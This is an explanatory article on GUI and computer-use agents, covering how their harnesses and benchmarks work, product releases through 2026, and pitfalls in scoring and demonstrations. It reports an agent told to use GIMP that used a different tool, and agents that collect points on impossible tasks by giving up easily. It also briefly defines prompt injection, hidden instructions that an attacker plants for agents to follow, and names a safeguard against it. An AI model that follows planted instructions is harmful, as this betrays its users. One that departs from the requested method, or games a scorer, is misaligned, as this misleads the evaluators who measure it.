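# The development of GUI agents and the speed of their benchmark gains since 2023

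## What a GUI agent does and how its performance is tested

A GUI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks through a graphical user interface (GUI), meaning the windows, menus and buttons that people operate with a mouse and keyboard. The user types a request in plain language, such as "export this spreadsheet as a CSV file", and the agent clicks and types until it finishes the task or stops without finishing. GUI agents are also called "computer-use agents".

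A GUI agent is built around a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and produces text. The model can only output a line describing an action, so ordinary software called the harness (or scaffold in some sources) performs the action and then takes a new screenshot. The harness supplies the model's instructions, view of the screen, tools and limits.

Researchers test GUI agents mostly with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Scores have risen quickly since 2023, but a score means little unless the reader knows what the agent could see, which actions the test software allowed, and what the testers counted as success.

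### One task from screenshot to final check

*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 369 desktop tasks drawn from forums, tutorials and the researchers' own ideas. One task, which the research organisation Epoch AI quotes as an example in its review of the benchmark, is "Make a duplicate of the last two slides for me, please."

Before the agent acts, a script starts a virtual machine, which is a complete computer running as a program on another computer. The script restores the machine from a saved snapshot so that every agent starts from the same state, and opens a presentation in LibreOffice Impress, a free alternative to PowerPoint. The harness then sends the model the instruction and a screenshot.

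If the column of slide thumbnails is too short to show the whole deck, a sensible first action is to scroll down. The harness scrolls and sends back a new screenshot showing the last two slides. The model clicks one, Shift-clicks the other, then copies and pastes them. The next screenshot shows a deck two slides longer, and the model outputs DONE.

That run is invented, but real ones look much like it. *ComputerSD* (2026), a paper on training such agents, includes the record of an agent turning on auto-save in Impress. The model first wrote that it would click the "Tools" menu, then left-clicked at coordinates (251, 68). After the next screenshot, it clicked "Options" in the open menu, at (268, 467).

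Grounding is the skill of turning a description of a screen element, such as "the Tools menu", into screen coordinates, such as (251, 68). It is separate from knowing that auto-save is under Tools, and an agent can have either skill without the other. Xie and colleagues examined 550 failed runs in 2024 and found misplaced clicks in more than three quarters of them, often alongside comments in which the model had described the right plan.

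The survey *Efficient GUI Agents* (2026) compresses the loop into one line:

$$a_t \sim \pi(g, o_t, m_t)$$

Here $g$ is the user's goal, $o_t$ is what the agent observes at step $t$, $m_t$ is whatever it keeps from earlier steps, and $a_t$ is its next action. The agent's policy $\pi$ gives each possible action a probability, and $\sim$ means that the agent draws its action from those probabilities. As a result, the same agent can succeed at a task in one run and fail at it in another.

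The memory term covers many possible designs. In their first experiments, Xie and colleagues gave each model only its three most recent observations and actions. *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough* (2026), a study of how these agents fail, describes a harness that also fetches relevant steps from a bank of past experience. An agent with too little memory can click the same dead button repeatedly because its input has no record that the last click failed.

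In OSWorld, a run ends when the model outputs DONE because it judges the task finished, when it outputs FAIL because it judges the task impossible, or when the agent exhausts its step budget, the largest number of actions or turns the harness permits. Xie and colleagues set the budget at 15 and thought that enough for most of their tasks. *OSWorld-Human*, a study of how efficiently agents work, lists later agents with budgets of 50 and 100. A larger budget gives an agent more room to notice a mistake and undo it, so scores from runs with different budgets are not quite comparable.

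After the agent stops, the test software does any tidying the task requires, such as saving the file. It then copies the relevant files out of the virtual machine and runs a script written for that task, which compares them with a target. The score depends only on the end state, so an agent that opened six wrong menus before duplicating the slides scores the same as one that opened the right menu first.

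The human baseline is the success rate of people attempting the same tasks. For OSWorld, these were computer science students with basic software skills who had not seen the tasks or the programs before. Xie and colleagues recorded whether each attempt was correct and how long it took (the median was just under two minutes). "Human level" on this benchmark therefore means the level of a capable newcomer to the software, and an experienced office worker might do much better.

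### Two ways to see the screen

The screenshot is the input closest to what a person sees. Its drawback is that the model must do all the grounding itself, picking an exact point from about two million pixels on a 1920 by 1080 screen.

An agent can instead read the accessibility tree, a text list of the elements on the screen. Operating systems provide this list for assistive software such as screen readers. The entry for a button gives its type, label, position and size. The model can copy the position straight into a click, so even a language model without vision can operate a computer this way.

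The list also has drawbacks. Xie and colleagues report that the raw tree can run to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process, so they filtered out most elements and attributes before passing it on. Even after filtering, they needed to allow about 6,000 tokens to fit 90% of screens. Some programs also support the tree poorly, so a visible button may be missing from the text.

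Harnesses can combine the two. One technique, Set-of-Mark, draws numbered boxes around the elements in the screenshot, and the model gives a box's number instead of coordinates. This works well enough for buttons, but less well when the action needs a precise point inside a box or when the screen holds hundreds of small elements, as a spreadsheet does. On the web, an agent may read the page's underlying structure instead of the accessibility tree.

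### Two ways to act

*OSWorld-MCP* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025) lists eleven basic operations that OSWorld agents use, which are roughly what a person can do with a keyboard and mouse: pressing a key, typing, moving the mouse, clicking, right-clicking, middle-clicking, double-clicking, dragging, scrolling, waiting and ending the run.

The other route is to use code to act on the file or program directly. *CUA-Universe* (2026), a training environment for agents that combine both routes, offers 14 commands for Impress, including `impress_duplicate_slide`. With that command, an agent can do the example task without thumbnails, scrolling or grounding. Jia and colleagues similarly note that installing an extension in the code editor VS Code takes at least four steps by mouse but one by tool call.

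In OSWorld, the model writes Python even to click, because the harness accepts actions as commands to a Python library that imitates a mouse and keyboard. The important distinction is whether the code works through the screen, as `click(300, 540)` does, or bypasses it, as would a script that opens a presentation file and copies two slides.

A checker that looks only at the end state accepts any method that reaches it, even one that departs from what the user asked for. Xie and colleagues describe an agent that was told to cut a clip from a video with GIMP, an image editor, but used a command-line video tool instead. That outcome would satisfy many users, but it isn't evidence that the agent can use GIMP.

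Jia and colleagues argue that it is inherently unfair to compare agents that have such tools with agents limited to the mouse. *RealGUINoise* (2026), a test of how agents cope with cluttered interfaces, let each agent keep its own inputs and actions and did not assume that the action sets were interchangeable. The harness may also contain several models. XLANG's *OSWorld* site, which the benchmark's makers run, describes a common arrangement in which a general model plans the steps and a specialised one does the grounding. A score listed under a model's name therefore usually reflects both the model and its harness.

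### Kinds of test, from stored screenshots to real work

The simplest tests cover a single step. The tester shows the agent a stored screenshot and an instruction such as "click the Save button", and the agent names a point or draws a box. *Towards Understanding Visual Grounding in Visual Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes the usual scoring rules. One checks whether the centre of the agent's box falls inside the correct region. Another divides the area shared by the agent's box and the correct box by the total area they cover. Such tests need few resources, are easy to repeat, and measure grounding separately from the agent's other abilities.

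Some single-step tests use recordings of whole tasks and require the agent to give the next action at each point. A serious weakness of these tests is that each recording shows only one way to do the task. If the person who made it duplicated the slides from a menu, an agent that proposes copying and pasting them is marked wrong, even though that would also work. The stored screenshots also don't change in response to the agent's actions. *Benchmarking General Mobile Assistants in Challenging Real-World Scenarios* (2026) points out that in real use each action changes what comes next, and the agent has to deal with its own errors.

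An agent can score high on single steps and still have a mediocre score on whole tasks. If it gets each step right 95% of the time, and a task needs ten correct steps in a row with no chance to recover, it finishes the task about 60% of the time ($0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$). This calculation isn't a reliable way to convert step accuracy into task success, because real agents can sometimes recover and their errors tend to cluster on the hard steps.

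In simulated environments, the agent's actions take effect in a virtual machine, a copy of a website or an emulated phone, and a program checks the result. OSWorld runs real programs in its virtual machines, but it is still a simulation because the work is done only for the test. AndroidWorld tests agents on an emulated Android device, generating new details for a task each time it is run and checking the device's state afterwards.

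Checks of this kind take a lot of work. Xie and colleagues wrote 134 different evaluation functions and estimate that the whole benchmark took them about 1,800 hours. They also included 30 tasks that cannot be done, mostly because they ask for features that do not exist. The correct response to these tasks is FAIL, so an agent that gives up easily will score some points without any skill, and Xie and colleagues saw this happen.

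Live websites are harder to control. The page may change between one agent's attempt and the next, and the tester cannot check the company's database to see whether a booking went through. Some OSWorld tasks have this problem too, as Epoch AI estimates that about 10% of them depend on live data from the internet. In one, the agent must find a cheap New York hotel on TripAdvisor, and the checker looks for particular items at exact places in the page's code, so a redesign of the site would make the task impossible to pass. When a test runs entirely on live sites, a person or another AI model often judges the run from its record.

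In real use, an agent works on a person's own files and accounts. There is usually no target file to compare the result with, so evaluators have to rely on evidence such as whether the user kept the result, how often they had to step in, or whether a client would have paid for it. Mistakes can also have lasting effects. Xie and colleagues chose virtual machines partly because an agent running in one cannot irreversibly damage the host computer, but a person's own inbox has no such protection. Evidence from real use is the closest to what most people want to know, but it is also the hardest to compare from year to year because the tasks, users and software all change at once.

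### Counting unfinished work

With longer tasks, benchmark designers have to decide how to score work that is nearly complete. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), a benchmark that grades the process as well as the result, breaks one office assignment into more than a dozen numbered parts that can serve as checkpoints, such as creating a workbook, adding totals with formulas, inserting a chart, and building a presentation that uses the chart.

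Take a made-up task with ten checkpoints. The agent builds the workbook, the chart and the slides correctly, meets nine of the ten, and saves the presentation under the wrong name. There are two common ways to score this:

- Binary completion gives credit only for a task finished in full. The agent gets 0.
- The partial score is the share of checkpoints met. The agent gets 9/10, or 90%.

For a whole benchmark of $N$ tasks, where task $i$ has $k_i$ checkpoints and the agent meets $c_i$ of them, binary completion is the share of tasks with $c_i = k_i$, and the partial score is

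$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{c_i}{k_i}$$

Short-task benchmarks mostly report a "success rate", the share of tasks an agent completes, with no partial credit. OSWorld's scoring is close to this, but it can award a fraction of a point when an agent partly achieves the goal.

The choice of measure can change how fast progress appears to be. On a benchmark of 100 tasks like the one above, an agent that missed only the file-name checkpoint in each task would have a partial score of 90% and a binary completion rate of 0%. If the next version saved files under the right name, the partial score would rise by ten points and the completion rate would rise from 0% to 100%. The same partial score can also reflect different amounts of usable work. An agent that finished 90 of the tasks and never started the other ten would also score 90%, but its user would have 90 finished jobs instead of none.

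## The systems released, from early research programs to the products of 2026

By 2017, researchers had neural networks that could click through web pages. In October 2024, Anthropic's Claude became the first leading AI model with publicly available computer use. By November 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all sold general models that could operate a computer, and OpenAI had already retired two of its earlier agents.

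Companies use "research preview" or "beta" for an early version that comes with a warning about mistakes. Many releases go first to developers through an application programming interface (API), which lets their own programs send requests to the model. An API is of little use to people who don't write software, so a company can call a model "available" for months before most people can try it.

The table gives access on the day of release, which often widened within weeks.

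| Date | System | Maker | What it could see and do | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | World of Bits | Stanford and OpenAI researchers | Pixels and text of small web pages; mouse and keyboard | Researchers |
| 2022 | CC-Net | DeepMind | Pixels and text of small web pages; mouse and keyboard | No public release |
| 2022 | ACT-1 | Adept | Contents of a web browser; clicking, typing, scrolling | Waiting list |
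| 2023 | Pix2Act | Google | Screenshots only; mouse and keyboard | Researchers |
| 2023 | AppAgent | Tencent | Phone screens with numbered elements; taps, swipes, typing | Researchers |
| 2023 | CogAgent | Tsinghua University and Zhipu AI | Screenshots of computers and phones; proposes the next action | Anyone able to run the model |
| January 2024 | SeeAct | Ohio State University | Screenshots and code of web pages; clicking, typing, selecting | Researchers |
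| 22 October 2024 | Claude computer use | Anthropic | Screenshots; cursor, clicks and typing on a computer the developer supplies | Developers, in public beta |
| December 2024 | Project Mariner | Google | Pages in the Chrome browser; clicking, typing, scrolling | Selected testers |
| 23 January 2025 | Operator | OpenAI | Screenshots of its own remote browser; mouse and keyboard | US subscribers to ChatGPT Pro |
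| 17 July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | OpenAI | A virtual computer with two browsers and a command line | Pro, Plus and Team subscribers |
| October 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Computer Use | Google | Screenshots, mainly of browsers; clicks and typing | Developers, in preview |
| Early 2026 | Claude Cowork | Anthropic | A user's files, the web and desktop programs | Paying subscribers, in research preview |
| Early 2026 | GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | General model with computer use built in | Developers and Codex users |
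| June 2026 | Gemini 3.5 Flash with computer use | Google | Browsers, desktops and phones | Developers and business customers |
| 9 July 2026 | ChatGPT Work | OpenAI | Files, apps and browser; on desktop, the user's own computer | All plans on desktop; paid plans on web and mobile |
| 3 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | General model with computer use | Selected organisations, then paid plans and developers |
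| 22 September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | General model for coding, research and office work | Developers, through the API |
| 29 September 2026 | GPT-6.1 Sol | OpenAI | General model with improved computer use | Pro subscribers, then other paid plans |
| 26 October 2026 | GPT-6.1 Terra | OpenAI | Cheaper general model with computer use | Paid plans and developers |
| November 2026 | Computer use in the Gemini app for macOS | Google | Local files, Mac programs and websites | US subscribers to paid Google AI plans, in English |

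### Small networks and practice pages, 2017 to 2022

World of Bits posed the problem in roughly its present form. The agent received a web page's pixels, text and elements, and responded with mouse movements and keystrokes. Most of the pages were small exercises with a short instruction, such as to click a named button or pick a date from a calendar. The researchers trained neural networks on recordings of people doing the exercises, then trained them further by trial and error, with rewards for success.

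CC-Net, a single agent, learned an enlarged set of the same exercises with far more human data, about 2.4 million recorded demonstrations. It still had no general knowledge of software, so teaching it to edit a spreadsheet would probably have required recordings of many people doing it.

The start-up Adept built ACT-1 to operate real software through a Chrome extension. In Adept's demonstrations, a user typed a request and watched the agent search a property website or enter a record in Salesforce, a customer database. Adept offered the public only videos and a waiting list.

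### General models put to work on screens, 2023 and early 2024

With vision-language models, researchers could write instructions, attach a screenshot and ask for the next action instead of recording demonstrations of each task. Training on a large part of the internet's text and images had already given the models some information about what a search box is for and where to find a phone's Wi-Fi settings.

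AppAgent and SeeAct both did this with GPT-4V, the version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that accepts images. AppAgent operated phone apps. Before attempting any tasks, it explored an app by itself or watched a person use it, and wrote notes on what each button did. SeeAct worked on websites. The model first described the next action in words, then matched the description to an element of the page. SeeAct's developers found that GPT-4V was much better at describing actions than at matching them to page elements, the grounding problem that Xie and colleagues later found in OSWorld.

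Pix2Act and CogAgent date from the same period, but their makers trained the models specifically for work on screens. Pix2Act was small and worked from pixels alone, without the page text that earlier agents had relied on. CogAgent was a vision-language model with 18 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and it took in larger images than most models of the time so that it could read small text and icons.

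All four were research releases. Someone with the right skills could run the code, but no company sold or supported it.

### Agents as products, October 2024 to the end of 2025

Anthropic opened computer use to developers on 22 October 2024, as part of the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It announced the feature in *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024) and offered it through its own API and the cloud services of Amazon and Google. Anthropic called it "experimental" and "at times cumbersome and error-prone". Claude had trouble with scrolling, dragging and zooming, and the company advised developers to begin with low-risk tasks. One early customer, the coding company Replit, was using it to test apps while its own agent was still building them.

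Developers also had to provide a computer for Claude to operate, because Anthropic did not host one, as Willison (2024) explained on the day of the launch in *Initial explorations of Anthropic's new Computer Use capability*. Anthropic had released a model and left most of the harness to its customers.

Google followed in December 2024 with Project Mariner, a research prototype that worked through a Chrome extension. ITPro's *OpenAI unveils its Operator agent to help users automate tasks* (2025) describes the agents Google launched with its Gemini 2.0 models as a "limited release".

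OpenAI's Operator, released on 23 January 2025, was much closer to a consumer product. The user typed a request on a website, and Operator carried it out in a browser running on OpenAI's servers. Willison noted in *Introducing Operator* that it was at first open only to US subscribers to the $200-a-month ChatGPT Pro. He also thought its interface looked very similar to Anthropic's October demonstration, with a chat panel on the left and a visible screen beside it.

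Operator came with many restrictions. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025), it asked the user to take over for logins, payment details and CAPTCHAs (puzzles websites use to keep out bots). It was supposed to ask for approval before submitting an order or sending an email, and OpenAI had trained it to refuse banking transactions. OpenAI acknowledged that Operator struggled with slideshows and calendars.

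Operator ran on a new OpenAI model, the Computer-Using Agent (CUA), which combined GPT-4o's ability to read images with further training on graphical interfaces. OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) includes tests on full desktops as well as websites, but Operator offered only a browser. Anyone dating OpenAI's desktop agents from its product releases alone would therefore have placed them too late.

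ChatGPT agent replaced Operator on 17 July 2025. It kept Operator's visual browser and added a text-only browser, a command line for running code, and connections to services such as Gmail. These all ran on one virtual computer, so the agent could download a file in the browser, edit it with code and view the result on screen. The underlying model belonged to the same family as o3, one of OpenAI's general reasoning models, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025).

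OpenAI said this mixture of tools lets the agent choose the most efficient route. It also means that a good spreadsheet from ChatGPT agent isn't necessarily evidence of GUI skill, since the agent could have written the file with code.

OpenAI limited Pro subscribers to 400 messages a month and other paying users to 40, and said it was still working on access for the European Economic Area and Switzerland (*Introducing ChatGPT agent*, 2025). Enterprise and education customers got the agent on 8 August (OpenAI release notes, *ChatGPT agent*, 2025).

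Google also made its computer-use model separate from the ordinary Gemini 2.5, and released it to developers in October 2025 as Gemini 2.5 Computer Use.

While other developers released specialised agents, Anthropic put computer use into its main model from the beginning. It said it was teaching Claude "general computer skills" instead of building tools for individual tasks. OpenAI and Google put computer use into their main models in 2026.

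### A standard feature of general models, 2026

With GPT-5.4, OpenAI built computer use into a general model, so developers no longer have to switch to a second model when a task involves a screen. NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.4 With Native Computer-Use Capabilities* describes the model as able to operate devices and applications directly, including spreadsheets, documents and presentations.

Google did the same in June with Gemini 3.5 Flash, one of its faster and cheaper models. Computer use had previously required the separate Gemini 2.5 model, according to The Decoder's *Google bakes computer control directly into Gemini 3.5 Flash*. The new version worked in browsers and on desktops and mobile devices, and developers could combine it with tools such as Search and Maps. Google offered business customers two optional safeguards. One requires the user to confirm sensitive or irreversible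 actions, and the other stops a task when the system detects a prompt injection. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document for an agent to follow.

The consumer products also moved from the companies' computers to the user's own. *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks by XLANG Lab and collaborators, lists several commercial systems as able to manage files and operate desktop programs on a user's behalf. They include Anthropic's Claude Cowork; OpenAI's Codex, which began as a coding agent; and OpenClaw, an open-source agent that belongs to none of the large AI companies. Codex gained computer use on Windows on 29 May 2026, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* (2026).

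ChatGPT Work followed on 9 July. OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026) describes an agent that can work on a project for hours. In the desktop app, it can click, type and move files in the background while the user does something else, and it can repeat a job on a schedule. OpenAI made the desktop app, with Work, available on every plan, including the free one. Two weeks later, OpenAI began letting Enterprise and Edu users control their computers through ChatGPT by voice.

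On 3 September, OpenAI gave company administrators settings to allow or block particular Mac and Windows programs, restrict uploads and downloads, and decide how long a website approval lasts, according to its *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* (2026). Operator had no need for program blocking because it could not access the programs on users' computers.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra the same day (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*). The company called it the world's best computer-use model and said it could, among other things, fill in forms, update customer records, organise a calendar, and install and test software. On the first day, only a group of organisations had access, with paid ChatGPT plans, the API and the cloud services of Microsoft and Amazon to follow within days (OpenAI, *GPT-6 Astra*). For Enterprise customers, access was off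 until an administrator turned it on. A week later, OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* page for business customers listed the model as available in ChatGPT Work, Codex and the API.

Claude Opus 5.5 came out on 22 September. *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (Franzen, 2026) describes it as a model for long-running coding agents, research and professional work, with API prices 20% below those of Opus 5. The description does not mention screens, although Anthropic had put computer use in the title of its announcement two years earlier.

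By late October OpenAI also offered computer use in its cheaper models. GPT-6.1 Sol, released on 29 September, was better at computer use than GPT-6 Sol, and GPT-6.1 Terra replaced GPT-5.6 Terra on 26 October. Terra can fill in forms, copy invoices into accounting software and edit videos, according to IT-Administrator's *KI-Modell für den Büroalltag* ("AI model for everyday office work"), and costs developers half as much as its predecessor. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) list the Plus, Pro, Business, Enterprise and Edu plans in the rollout.

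Google brought computer use to its Gemini app for Mac in November. Users can watch the agent in a live preview, pause or stop it, and keep working while it runs. At launch it worked only in English and only for people in the United States with a paid Google AI plan, according to The News International's *Google adds AI-powered computer use to Gemini app on macOS*.

On 13 November OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Wallet, in which a user saves a card once and then approves each purchase with Face ID or a similar check. The agent pays with a substitute card credential and never receives the real number, according to OpenAI's *Mga note ng pag-release* (2026), the Filipino edition of its release notes. The user now only has to approve the purchase, whereas Operator handed back the browser at the payment step, which was one of its most visible interruptions.

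### From first demonstration to general availability

The length of the gap depends heavily on which systems are compared. World of Bits came seven years before Claude's public beta, and ACT-1 came about two years before it. People who didn't write software had to wait another 93 days for Operator, which at launch was available only in the United States and required paying $200 a month.

Operator took longer to reach a wider public. OpenAI planned from the start to extend it to the cheaper Plus plan, whose subscribers got its abilities 175 days after launch, under the name ChatGPT agent. Free users got them with the desktop release of July 2026, almost 18 months after Operator launched. Google took about 23 months to go from the Project Mariner prototype to computer use in its Mac app, which was still limited to one country and one language.

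GPT-6 Astra became broadly available about a week after its announcement, compared with six months for Operator. OpenAI had to build Operator's remote browser, takeover procedure and approval steps. Astra went into products that already had them, so releasing it mostly meant adding a model to a list. The shorter wait is therefore not a measure of technical progress, and the wait for a new kind of product may still be long.

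The dates when GUI agents became available can also differ considerably between countries. ChatGPT agent was unavailable in Europe at launch, and the Mac version of Gemini launched only in the United States.

### Products withdrawn or merged

Few of the early products still exist under their original names. On 17 July 2025, OpenAI added a note to its Operator announcement saying that Operator was now part of ChatGPT agent. OpenAI also wrote that the separate Operator website would close within weeks, and the site has since closed.

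OpenAI has also retired ChatGPT agent. In its help article *ChatGPT agent*, it now tells users that the agent is no longer available and directs them to ChatGPT Work for longer tasks, or to a cloud browser for some web tasks. The article gives no retirement date. OpenAI released the agent in July 2025 and its successor in July 2026, so the agent probably lasted a little over a year.

In July 2026, OpenAI merged the Codex desktop app into the new ChatGPT desktop app. It also began to withdraw Atlas, a separate web browser with agent features, and planned to shut it down on 9 August, according to Pulse 2.0's *OpenAI Introduces ChatGPT Work And Deprecates Atlas Browser*. OpenAI planned to move most of Atlas's features into ChatGPT's built-in browser and its Chrome extension. Google's separate Gemini 2.5 model lost its main purpose once Gemini 3.5 Flash had the same skill.

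A newer product can be worse than its predecessor at particular jobs. On OpenAI's community forum, in the thread *Agent mode menu disappeared after recent performance issues (Plus plan)*, one user complained that ChatGPT Work could open LinkedIn but couldn't continue once the site asked for a login, because it couldn't hand the browser over to the user, as its predecessor, ChatGPT agent, could. This is one person's unverified report, and OpenAI may have changed the feature since.

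### Demonstrations, availability and reliability

A company chooses the tasks in its demonstration, and usually the recording too. OpenAI illustrated GPT-6 Astra's computer use with short clips, which it described in a footnote to the announcement as edited excerpts. Such editing isn't dishonest, since few people would watch a full-length recording of a form being filled in, but viewers see a success without learning how many attempts it took.

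A bit of arithmetic shows how much this can hide. Suppose that an agent succeeds at some task in 30% of attempts. If its maker films five independent attempts, the chance of at least one success to show is

$$1 - 0.7^5 \approx 0.83$$

The video would look the same as one from an agent that never fails.

OpenAI was unusually open about Operator's reliability. It published a small table of prompts showing how many times the agent succeeded in ten attempts at each. Operator succeeded all ten times at building a shopping list in the to-do app Todoist and at making a Spotify playlist of popular 1990s songs. It found a suitable townhouse on the property site Redfin in three of ten attempts, and formatted text correctly in an unfamiliar online editor in four.

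The wording of the request also mattered. OpenAI asked the agent to find a London concert hall for 150 people for a given date and budget. It succeeded three times out of ten, and eight out of ten when the prompt added exact hours and a hint to look in the site's filter menu. A demonstrator who knows the website will tend to include such details without thinking, but a new user probably won't.

Even these figures come from a handful of prompts that OpenAI picked to illustrate strengths and weaknesses, so they can't be averaged into a success rate for Operator. Ten attempts is also a small sample. An agent that succeeds 75% of the time would get ten out of ten in about one of every 18 sets of ten attempts ($0.75^{10} \approx 0.056$).

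Wide access to an agent doesn't mean that it will finish the job. Companies released all the 2024 and early 2025 products with explicit warnings about errors, and released them partly to find the errors. The agents have since improved, and the warnings have become less prominent. But in XLANG Lab's tests on tasks that take a person a median of about 1.6 hours, the best system completed 20.6%. It ran on Claude Opus 4.8, which customers could already use.

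Release dates can also make a capability seem newer than it is. A company may hold back a working agent because it is worried about misuse or can't yet afford to run it for everyone. OpenAI's CUA could operate a whole desktop in tests when the public could only pay for a version limited to a browser.

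## Scores on single clicks, simulated websites and simulated phones

Researchers can measure how much agents have improved by giving the same tasks to agents built years apart. On AndroidWorld, a set of tasks on an emulated phone, the best agent finished 30.6% of them in May 2024, and a newer one finished 86.5% in November 2026. Most of the early benchmarks have less complete records. Some have no human baseline, and researchers have corrected, shortened or replaced others, so scores from before and after those changes aren't directly comparable.

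### Choosing the next action on a stored page

Mind2Web, released in June 2023, tests whether an agent can choose the next action on a stored copy of a web page. It has more than 2,000 tasks, such as booking a hotel on Airbnb, from 137 websites. Each task comes with a recording of a person doing it. At every step, the agent picks a page element and an operation (click, type or select), and the scorer compares its choice with the person's.

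*Synapse* (2023), a paper on a web agent, describes the three test sets. One has 252 tasks on websites the agent may have seen in training, another has 177 tasks on ten new websites, and the third has 912 tasks from subject areas missing from the training data.

A real web page can contain thousands of elements, too many for the language models of 2023 to read at a reasonable cost. *Mind2Web* (2023), the paper that introduced the benchmark, therefore used a small model to shortlist the likely elements and a larger model to choose among them through multiple-choice questions. An agent built this way doesn't have to find a point on the screen, so its accuracy isn't comparable with scores for clicking.

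Some actions that a user would accept count as wrong under the answer key. The agent in *ScribeAgent* (2024) lost credit for choosing an element nested inside the expected one, even when the two did the same thing. It also lost credit for clicking on a text box before typing, because the answer key lists typing as the first step. Such rules make agents look worse than they are. They also make it hard to set a human baseline, because one person's recorded choices define the right answers.

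Researchers have since built a live version, Online-Mind2Web. Yutori's *Computer-use leaderboards* lists 97.7% as the best score on it in August 2026. That score isn't comparable with scores on the stored-page test, because it counts whole tasks on real websites.

### Clicking on a named element

ScreenSpot tests only whether an agent can point to the right place on a screen. In *SeeClick*, Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024) collected more than 600 screenshots from phones, desktop computers and websites, and had annotators write instructions and draw a box around each target. The benchmark has 1,272 instructions, according to *GUI-Actor* (2025), a paper on grounding.

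The agent answers each instruction with a point $(x, y)$. If the target's box runs from $x_1$ to $x_2$ across the screen and from $y_1$ to $y_2$ down it, the click counts when

$$x_1 \le x \le x_2 \quad \text{and} \quad y_1 \le y \le y_2$$

Any click outside the target's box scores zero, however close it lands. The agent's accuracy is the share of its clicks that land inside.

SeeClick, which Cheng and colleagues trained for this task, scored 53.4%, and GPT-4V scored 16.2%. Icons were much harder to hit than text. On desktop screens, SeeClick hit 72.2% of the text targets but only 30.0% of the icons. In October 2026, *Seg2Click* reported that a nine-billion-parameter model scored 92.06% overall and 92.9% on the same desktop icons.

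ScreenSpot-v2 is a corrected edition with the same number of items but without the original's wrong boxes and ambiguous instructions. The Seg2Click model scored 94.10% on it, the method in *Your VLM Knows What to Inspect* (2026) scored 94.3%, and the model in *GroundAnything* (2026) scored 95.60%. Seg2Click and the *GroundAnything* model are only 1.5 points apart here, but on the harder ScreenSpot-Pro they scored 55.22% and 75.96%, a gap of almost 21 points. ScreenSpot seems saturated, since it no longer distinguishes good systems from better ones.

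### Small targets in professional software

In *ScreenSpot-Pro*, Li, Meng and colleagues (2025) objected that ScreenSpot used cropped screenshots of easy, everyday software. They asked people with at least five years' experience of programs such as Photoshop, AutoCAD and MATLAB to press a shortcut key during their normal work whenever they wanted to capture the screen and label a target. The benchmark, first posted on 3 January 2025, has 1,581 instructions, each with its own full-size screenshot.

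The average target in ScreenSpot-Pro covers 0.07% of the screen, compared with 2.01% in ScreenSpot. Many models shrink the screenshot before they process it, which makes the target even smaller. Qwen-VL, which Cheng and colleagues used to build SeeClick, works at 448 by 448 pixels, where the average ScreenSpot-Pro target is roughly 12 pixels wide.

The best model that Li and colleagues tested, OS-Atlas-7B, hit 18.9% of the targets. They then had GPT-4o suggest where on the screen to look, cropped the image to those areas, and had OS-Atlas-7B search inside them. This raised accuracy to 48.1% without further training. *MHVF* (2026), which collects published scores on the benchmark, lists a method that reached 49.7% with OS-Atlas-7B, also without further training and without a second model.

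Zooming still helps much stronger models. *GroundCascade* (Phoulady and Ahmady Phoulady, 2026) tested a 32-billion-parameter model that scored 73.69% from the whole screenshot alone and 82.67% with a second look at an enlarged crop around its first answer. The second look corrected 184 wrong clicks but made 42 correct ones wrong. A crop can cut off the toolbar or panel that shows which of several similar buttons is the right one.

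Phoulady and Ahmady Phoulady reached 85.33% on ScreenSpot-Pro, the highest score on its official leaderboard in November 2026, by using a second model when the two looks at a screenshot gave different results. They also cite higher scores for two general models, 87.9% for GPT-5.5 with a cropping method called GUI-Lens and 92.7% for GPT-6 Astra, the latter reported by OpenAI itself.

### Why good clicking doesn't finish the task

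Cheng and colleagues argue that better grounding leads directly to better results on whole tasks, and they have some evidence. After training on 2,800 recordings of small web exercises, SeeClick completed 67.0% of the exercises. Qwen-VL, trained on the same recordings but without the extra grounding training, completed 48.4%.

But a pointing test leaves out the planning and error-checking that a whole task requires.

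Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, looked for the earliest decisive mistake in each of 122 failed runs from five web and desktop benchmarks. The main causes were poor planning and failure to check the result, well ahead of misplaced clicks and other execution errors. Misplaced clicks had appeared in most of the OSWorld failures that Xie and colleagues examined in 2024. The two studies used different agents and tasks, and Dong and colleagues allowed only one cause per run, so the contrast is weak evidence of a change over time. Such a change would fit the grounding scores, which show that modern agents misplace fewer clicks.

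### From practice pages to working websites

MiniWoB++ is the oldest of the simulated environments. It extends the practice pages of World of Bits to roughly 100 small exercises, each with endless variations, and a script in the page checks the result. The exercises are easy for people, who completed all of them in a version for phones. Agents have scored high since at least the start of 2024, when Cheng and colleagues listed 86.1% for WebGUM, an agent that read the page's code as well as its image.

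MiniWoB++ scores do not form a single series because researchers have chosen different exercises. Cheng and colleagues used two sets, one of 45 exercises and one of 35, and the phone version used 62.

*WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) replaced the practice pages with working websites: a shop, a discussion forum, a site for software projects and a system for managing an online store. The researchers filled these with data from real sites and ran them on their own computers, so that nothing would change between tests. They also included a map, a calculator and a copy of Wikipedia. The benchmark has 812 tasks, made by filling in the blanks in 241 templates.

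One task is to post a question asking whether a visitor needs a car in New York. After the agent has finished, a program checks the result in stages:

1. It finds the web address of the newest post.
2. It confirms that the address belongs to the forum's New York section.
3. It opens the post and extracts the text.
4. It looks for the words "a car in NYC".

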